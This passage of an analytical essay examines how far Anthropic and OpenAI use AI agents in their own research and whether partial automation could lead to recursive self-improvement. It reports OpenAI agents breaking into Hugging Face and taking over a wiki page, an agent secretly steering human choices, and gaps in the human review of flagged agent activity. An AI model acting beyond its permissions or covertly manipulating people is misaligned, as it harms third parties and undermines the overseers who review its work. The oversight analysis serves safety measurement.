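The index was under 1% in February, so *f* must have been under 1% too, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both months. If *f* was 1% in August, the true share would still be about 25%. A constant bias in Claude's favour therefore can't explain the rise.

Rater bias may have had a larger effect by August, because there was probably much more work close to the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", and a generous rater could have classified a lot of it as "leads". Checking the ratings against employees' accounts helps with this problem. METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, but remembering who planned a task is probably easier than imagining how long it would have taken without AI.

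Any measure with a cut-off can also rise suddenly while the underlying ability improves gradually. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to that level within a few months. The remaining tasks may be much further from AL4, so the rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude will lead everything by the following summer.

A quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the next model's improvement. Deciding to start a large training run may take one meeting but can matter more than months of debugging.

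### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. Until June, it had used less than one.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An agent that runs day and night supplies three a day, so 3.1 is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running around the clock. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure of 5.7 from an OpenAI post in November, which is equivalent to nearly two such agents. This is a lot of use, but it doesn't mean that agents do three or six times as much research as people, because an agent that took twice as long over the same job would add twice as many agent-workdays.

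The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The company also announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so a system that only occasionally completed such tasks might qualify. It also requires a person to define the task, and tests of whole research projects suggest that this is a large part of the difficulty.

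OpenAI sorted agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks to find out what researchers use them for. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which exaggerates the difference between planning and coding. If an agent wrote a one-page research plan and a hundred pages of code to carry it out, planning would be only about 1% of its output, even though the plan determined the rest. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents do little of this work.

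Some of the most useful evidence is that researchers now ask other people for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. To cause this decline, agents have to solve real problems often enough that people ask them first, though they don't have to be brilliant.

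OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's supply of computing power also grew considerably over that period. OpenAI doesn't separate the two causes.

The record also came in a month when OpenAI was restricting work on Astra, its most capable model. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training, and on 7 August it added restrictions because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount they used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

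A company can run many experiments while doing less work on its best model, so the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress at the frontier. OpenAI's researchers apparently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, since the freed chips were in use again within a week. Automating more of the coding would lengthen that queue without making it move faster, unless agents also helped researchers choose better experiments or run them with less compute.

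### Success and intervention in daily use

Both companies use AI to judge how often agents succeed in real work. Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person had to step in. Its success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

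These results are compatible, because an open-ended task can be short and a long task can have a precise specification. OpenAI's figure is more informative about how long an agent can work unattended. Suppose the chance of getting through a task without an intervention is one half at six hours, and that it halves again with every further six hours. For a task of three eight-hour days, it would be

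(1/2)²⁴ᐟ⁶ = 1/16

So about 94% of successful three-day tasks would need a person to step in at least once. This estimate assumes a steady halving, but it shows how OpenAI can have an "intern" for tasks of a few days that its researchers still have to supervise.

A few corrections over three days may still be worthwhile for the researcher, since they take much less time than doing the task and leave the researcher free to supervise other agents in between. For full recursive self-improvement, though, agents would have to need no corrections, or AI would have to make them.

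Both success rates may be too high. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. Anthropic's judge might count a session as a success because the user accepted the code, even if the code failed a week later. Staff may also have learned which tasks not to give agents, which would raise both rates.

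The last of these could work the other way. As models improve, people tend to give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. Anthropic groups tasks by difficulty to partly correct for this, but warns that changes in workload can still cause short-term fluctuations.

### Human review as a bottleneck

An engineer who spent 10% of the week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 80% of the week to read it all just as carefully with eight times as much code per engineer. To ease its review bottleneck, Anthropic now has Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before staff can merge it.

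In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, if it had read every change. This result is valuable because the people who wrote and approved the code had missed all of these bugs. But the test can't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs that people had caught.

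The company expects that once Claude writes code as well as people do, they will stop writing it and only review Claude's. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although they didn't all agree. If people do stop writing code, all their coding time will go into specifying and checking, and the speed of checking will matter even more.

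Pistillo and colleagues cite an October study in which Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, a session could finish up to five times as fast. Research would probably speed up much less, because people may not need the results sooner. For example, a session that finishes at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning adds 15 hours of idle time but may not delay anything.

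People can also review work without properly checking it. In another Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly instructed an AI agent to favour one option in a decision, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time. The agent's influence can't be judged from that figure without knowing how often they would have chosen the option anyway. The result is still a reason for caution about level 4, where the AI prepares the work and a person approves it.

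Separately, dedicated safety staff look for signs that agents have behaved badly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work per week, and people look at about 50 of these. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week. Safety staff therefore read about one in every one to two million.

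Pistillo and colleagues conclude from such figures that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. This is a fair description of dedicated safety review but misleading for review as a whole, because engineers also see much of what their own agents do. A small safety review team could easily fall behind. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, a team that reads 50 a week would need almost two years, though it would presumably work faster in an emergency.

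Delays also occur after a problem is noticed. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

### What outsiders have checked

METR has assessed Anthropic's evidence on automated R&D at least twice. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that this part didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems such as the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

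METR had much better access for its second assessment, published on 5 November. For about 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that people, using AI as an assistant, were still making most of the progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

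This broadly agrees with Anthropic's index, which puts most work at AL3 and none at AL5. But it isn't an audit of the index or the code shares. The central questions were whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of that was due to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR also looked at informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Those who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between the 12-fold estimate and the doubling in the company's pace is a good reason not to treat individual estimates as estimates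 of progress.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

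People with similar information can disagree about what it means. In a November filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Pistillo and colleagues report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already met that definition, based on her reading of the METR report and Anthropic's policy.

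METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic. OpenAI chose what to include in its September report, and its record of disclosure is uneven. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged days before the report that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

### Better measures

An average such as 26% does not show whether AI already does everything in some part of the company. Suppose Anthropic had ten research projects, each with the six kinds of work on Epoch AI's list, and Claude led 16 of the 60 tasks. Claude might lead one or two tasks in every project, or all six tasks in two projects and four tasks elsewhere. The average is 27% in both cases, but in the second, two projects could run from idea to result with people only supervising.

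Pistillo and colleagues call these closed loops and want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task. Kernel work is a likely place for one to appear first, because a program can score the results. The argument is limited because people still approve the work at AL4, and Anthropic says it found no part of its R&D at AL5. Still, a company could easily report the levels for each project or kind of work, which would be more useful than a single percentage.

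Pistillo and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. An agent can lead thousands of debugging tasks without making any such decision, and they write that people still make the consequential ones.

When Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026, most data came from benchmarks, and there was little on the consequences of automation. Nobody outside the companies knew, for example, whether AI helped safety teams as much as other teams, or how often its errors got past human reviewers. The companies' September reports answered some questions about how much AI does, but very few of these. Both papers propose measures that would help:

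| Measure | What it would reveal | Proposed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether people are moving from coding to checking | Chan and colleagues |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Whether computing is replacing labour | Chan and colleagues |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether automation has reached the choices that matter most | Chan and colleagues |
| Computing power that agents can assign to experiments without approval | How far an agent could pursue its own direction | Pistillo and colleagues |
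| Share of planted flaws that nobody catches | Whether monitors and reviewers work | Pistillo and colleagues |

None of these measures is reliable alone. If a company spends $900 million on computing for R&D and $100 million on researchers, capital's share of that spending is 90%. The share would rise if AI replaced some of the researchers, but also if the company bought more chips for a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together, such as capital's share and the number of researchers. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

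The test with planted flaws is the most direct check on human review. Someone would add flaws to agents' work, such as a hidden way for an attacker to get into a program, and count how many both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Airport security already tests screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray displays. Apollo has run similar tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might benefit from a rule requiring them. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

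Publishing the results could expose commercial secrets or help an attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive measures to governments in confidence, and that the public might see only industry-wide totals. Officials could then examine the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, without competitors seeing it.

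## Whether partial automation leads to self-improvement

Whether AI development can speed itself up while people still direct it depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. People debated this long before AI could write useful code.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that what he called an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

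Partial automation might not lead to self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the process could slow down if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something else it needs. A machine that is twice as good at research will make slower progress if the next improvement is three times as hard. Good's argument also starts from a machine that needs no human help, so it doesn't cover a period in which AI does only part of the research.

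Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI able to improve the process that produces its own intelligence would differ from earlier sources of progress. Evolution improved animals and people improved their tools, but evolution and the human brain themselves worked in much the same way throughout. He expected this self-improvement either to stop quickly or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require an unlikely balance between the two.

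He compared this with the first nuclear reactor. If each fission triggers 0.9994 further fissions on average, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total and the reaction stops. At 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. The two reactors are almost identical, but someone who saw only the one at 0.9994 might conclude that reactors are harmless.

Hanson doubted that one project could leap ahead of everyone else in this way. He noted that tools have long helped people make better tools. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately used its own inventions to work on the next ones, without outgrowing the rest of the industry. Hanson also thought that intelligence depends mostly on knowing a great deal, which takes time, and that developers would copy or buy improvements from one another. He did expect fast growth eventually, but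 in the economy as a whole rather than in one machine that left it behind. In an article from the same year, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might one day double in a week to a month.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't improved their users' brains, which did most of the work. Similarly, a coding agent that leaves a researcher to choose every experiment doesn't improve the researcher's brain, and the researcher still does most of the work.

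Others expect AI's share of the work to grow step by step, with no clear moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it, so progress should already be fast by the time it is excellent. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, describes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* how thousands of specialised tools each make research a little easier. For example, researchers once worked out by hand the gradients they needed to train each type of network, but this is now done with software. In Drexler's account, the research process as a whole improves itself without any single system having to improve itself.

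Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, is more sceptical. He argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents waste and repeat more work as their number grows. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but with progress closer to linear than exponential.

These views have different implications for a period like the present. If Yudkowsky is right, modest gains today are a poor guide to the future, because the loop could be just short of its threshold. If Hanson is right, the gains should spread among many companies, and none should pull far ahead. If automation is gradual, each increase in AI's share of the work should speed up development somewhat, which would give people a warning. So far, AI has taken on more of the work over several years, which fits gradual automation best, although a gradual approach to a threshold would look much the same.

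### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Amdahl's law expresses Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart in numbers. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of the work is done 4 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325 of what it was, so the whole project goes about 3.1 times as fast. If 26% of the work, the share that Claude leads at Anthropic, takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.35 times as fast.

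These are illustrations, not estimates for any company. Work that Claude leads still takes people some time to supervise, and Claude also speeds up work that people lead. If 26% of the work took no time and another 64% went twice as fast, the work as a whole would go 2.4 times as fast.

The law also shows how steady automation could suddenly accelerate research. If automated work takes no time, raising the automated share from 50% to 60% increases the overall speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases the speed from 10 to 100 times. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each further step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the last, so competing companies have a growing incentive to remove the remaining human steps, including the ones that keep the process safe. The gradual and threshold views are therefore less opposed than they seem,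 because AI's share could rise smoothly while the speed of research jumps near the end.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining tasks stay the same, and researchers may find that further progress needs new kinds of human work. The law also covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the faster research produces an AI that speeds up the next round by as much.

### A model of growth

To study many rounds, economists use a model of innovation developed by Charles Jones in the 1990s. Applied to AI software, it is

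growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the software. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing for the same result.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ is how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour gives twice the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same labour can produce.
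- *c* is a constant that sets the starting pace.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues work through one case in their September 2026 paper. The paper's 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress.

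The table compares their case with two others that start at the same pace. In the second, AI also does all the research, but λ is only 0.60, a value chosen for illustration. In the third, a fixed group of people does the research.

| Doubling of *A* | AI labour, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | AI labour, λ = 0.60, β = 1.00 | Fixed human labour, β = 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
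| Second | 3.4 months | 5.9 months | 9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14 months | 6 years |
| Ninth | 2 weeks | 3.5 years | 96 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 13 years | 192 years |

In the first case, software is improving more than ten times as fast as today by the end, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the second, AI runs the whole process without people, as full recursive self-improvement requires, but each step takes longer than the one before. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, though it produces much more progress than a fixed group of people would.

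If the trend in the first column continued, the doublings would become so short that software would reach an infinite level after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down well before then, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. A doubling every two weeks is also hard to reconcile with training runs that can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think there are ways around this problem, such as improving a finished model through further training and better tools instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go.

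Models of a software explosion give less extreme results when they include limits on how far software can improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled how far software might be from its ultimate limits. They guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

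### When people still do part of the research

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the work. How partial automation changes the result depends on how easily AI labour can replace human labour.

Suppose first that the two can partly replace each other, so that

*L* = (AI labour)^*a* × (human labour)^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the weight of AI in research. If human labour stays fixed and AI labour rises with *A*, growth accelerates when *a*λ is greater than β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, this requires *a* to be above 0.72. So the loop could start to accelerate while people still supplied more than a quarter of the research, measured by its weight in this formula. If λ/β were 0.9, no amount of automation would be enough.

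If only people can do some essential tasks, those tasks limit the overall speed-up however good AI becomes at the others, as in Amdahl's law, and progress eventually slows. An explosion is possible only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how partial automation could lead to self-improvement. In the model, a 1% rise in the level of technology increases the research AI can do with the same computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it addresses only whether AI can replace human thinking.

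A simplified example shows why the second effect matters. Say that people do 20% of the work and AI does the rest in no time, so research goes 5 times as fast as it would without AI. If the next doubling of *A* halves the human share to 10%, research goes 10 times as fast, so the speed-up doubles along with *A*, as it would if AI supplied all the labour. But if the doubling only cuts the human share to 18%, the speed-up rises by 11%. With the same λ and β as before, that wouldn't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the growth rate would fall by about 42%.

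Whether partial automation leads to self-improvement depends more on how quickly each improvement reduces the work left to people than on how much they do now. The share of work that Claude leads rose quickly in 2026, but the tasks it took on may have been the easiest to automate.

### Estimates of λ/β

Nobody has seen AI do all of AI research, so economists estimate λ/β from years when people did the research. They look at how much software improved for a given increase in research effort.

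Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean acceleration. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are also consistent with a loop that dies out.

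Paper counts are a crude measure. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that produced residual connections, which the Transformer depends on. Paper counts also omit companies' unpublished research.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, with estimates of OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, λ/β equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research inputs:

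λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The numbers are continuous growth rates. Each year, software efficiency rose about 3-fold (1.1), computing 3.7-fold (1.3) and staff 2.3-fold (0.85). The weights are the estimated shares of research spending that went to computing and to people. The result is just below the threshold, but the method excludes the outside research that OpenAI learned from. That research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

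All these estimates may also be too high. Computing power grew very rapidly while researchers collected the data, and some software improvements work much better on large models than on small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have needed more chips. During a software explosion, the supply of chips would stay roughly fixed.

Eth and Davidson conclude from the evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their reading is reasonable but adds little independent support. Davidson and Houlden explain that their own paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. A handful of researchers, often working together, produced most of this literature.

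### Scarce chips for experiments

A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. If the number of experiments can't grow, the extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which computing accounts for about two-thirds of the value of research inputs and its supply is fixed. Growth in AI labour then affects only the remaining third, so λ/β multiplied by one-third must exceed 1. Even their highest central estimate of λ/β, 1.9, gives about 0.6.

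That correction assumes that labour can replace some computing, but not easily. The true answer could be better or worse, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, and the outcome depends on λ/β as before. If σ is below 1, adding labour soon stops helping. For example, if computing and labour start out equal and equally important, and σ is 0.5, even infinite labour only doubles the total research effort.

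*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, that would suggest one can replace the other.

The first model gave this result, with σ estimated at 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of computing. The second model instead measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI model. The largest AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero,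 and a negative value is impossible in the model. At zero, research needs labour and large experiments in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments near full size. The data are also thin, with 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training each year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if it were the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the second estimate.

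Researchers already use small experiments to predict how large models will behave. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that number then stops growing unless the company gets more chips or the predictions keep improving. In the second model, more efficient training doesn't increase the number of experiments, because companies use the savings to train bigger models, which makes full-size experiments bigger too.

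Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's case for expecting a compute bottleneck. In many other industries, labour and equipment can't easily replace each other, and nobody has a good estimate of how easily they can in AI research. But figures from other industries may not carry over. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, one contributor points out that computing for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Someone who applied a strict bottleneck formula to a company with today's staff and only an abacus would have concluded that modern chips could speed up research by only a few times. This is a good argument against trusting such formulas across very large changes in computing power. It is a weaker argument against a bottleneck in the next few years,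 because experience with plentiful chips can't show how well researchers would cope without more of them.

Companies can also spend their revenue from AI on more chips and use them to develop better AI, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their analysis. This could ease the bottleneck, but chip factories and data centres take years to build and can meet resistance. In the US, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

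### Can AI take over research judgement?

Research judgement matters more when computing is scarce. If one idea in ten works and each takes a week to test on all of a team's chips, the team will need about ten weeks on average to find a good one. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five cuts this to five weeks, which is as useful as doubling the number of chips. Labour can therefore replace computing only if it includes good judgement. A million AI researchers who write perfect code but choose poor experiments would be much less useful than the growth model assumes.

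Some tests suggest that AI can learn this skill. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether AI and human experts could tell which of two ideas from published papers had performed better. On language-processing ideas, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Anthropic's next-step test also suggests that AI can learn this skill, except where the researcher had already made a strong choice.

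Judging a research idea by how it sounds is less useful than carrying it out. Chenglei Si and colleagues compared AI and human research ideas in a study with more than 100 natural language processing researchers, and reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. When the group later had other researchers carry out some of the ideas, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, which removed the AI's apparent lead.

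Wen's result suggests that people may not set a very high standard, at least when they choose between two publishable ideas. Setting a research direction is harder to test, because the results may take years to arrive and nobody can rerun the same company with a different strategy.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, have tried to measure the loop as it currently operates. They focus on "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. People could still be doing part of the work. The condition is

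(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of software on AI) > 1

For the first term, they use 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its relationship with training computing gives a value of about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. The middle term is then the percentage by which one more point raises research productivity. It has to be at least

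1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this measure it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that AI had provided no gain in February 2025. Models improved by 16 points over roughly that period, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded. From this, they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

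At 9%, a 1% improvement in software leads, through better AI and faster research, to a further improvement of about 0.56%. That leads to another 0.32% or so, and the improvements keep shrinking until they die out, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback of this strength would not set off an explosion, but if companies also keep adding chips and researchers, it would eventually make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

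The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on the estimate used for growth in software efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues list several. The table varies this estimate and keeps their other numbers the same.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Gain per point needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (pre-training of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training; used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
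| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, a higher estimate) | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough for an explosion. The conclusion depends on a number for which researchers' estimates differ by more than a factor of three. Those estimates also measure different things, and the 6.5 comes from training compute, so they don't show that an explosion has begun.

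The 9% is also uncertain, and could be too high or too low. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their gain, and it applies only to labour. If labour makes up about a third of research inputs and computing the rest, making people four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If half of the fourfold gain (one doubling) came from the last four points, the latest return would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

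METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calculation as a very loose first draft. They don't think the evidence for any single bottleneck is overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues go slightly further, writing that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are "likely approaching" it. They base this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for it. Chan and colleagues' broader case depends on the size of the workforce that full automation would create. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, which suggests that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a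 tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that AI companies now employ.

That estimate requires AI that does research as well as top experts and costs no more to run than today's models. Neither condition holds yet, and 2 million researchers would face the same shortage of chips for experiments. The comparison explains why the authors consider the possibility serious enough to prepare for, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

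A loop could also accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even perfect improvement of that process could only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with kernels. An observer could easily mistake a growth spurt in progress for the start of an explosion.

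Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to some skills. AI could become extremely good at coding and at making training more efficient while improving slowly at work where mistakes are harder to detect or data are scarce. The feedback loop needs only the skills used in AI research, so it could run for some time without much effect on the rest of the economy.

### Why experts disagree

Participants in the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe often misunderstood one another because they had different expectations of how automation would develop. The report describes four such expectations.

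| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the work |
| --- | --- |
| Explosion | The gain from AI rises from perhaps 20% to 10 times, 100 times and more, and AI soon takes over the tasks that held it up |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more tasks, but the extra research brings too little improvement to keep the process going |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and progress remains limited by others that it can't do |
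| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work for people |

All four fit most of what is known about 2026, since in each of them AI can write nearly all the code and lead a growing share of other tasks. The growth model covers the first two, which differ mainly in whether λ/β is above 1. The other two depend on which tasks remain, and no one has a good way to measure how hard those will be to automate.

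More data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence against it. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of a deep limitation, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once developers fixed them. Similarly, one side can interpret a rise in the automated share as acceleration, while the other can interpret it as AI using up the easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones.

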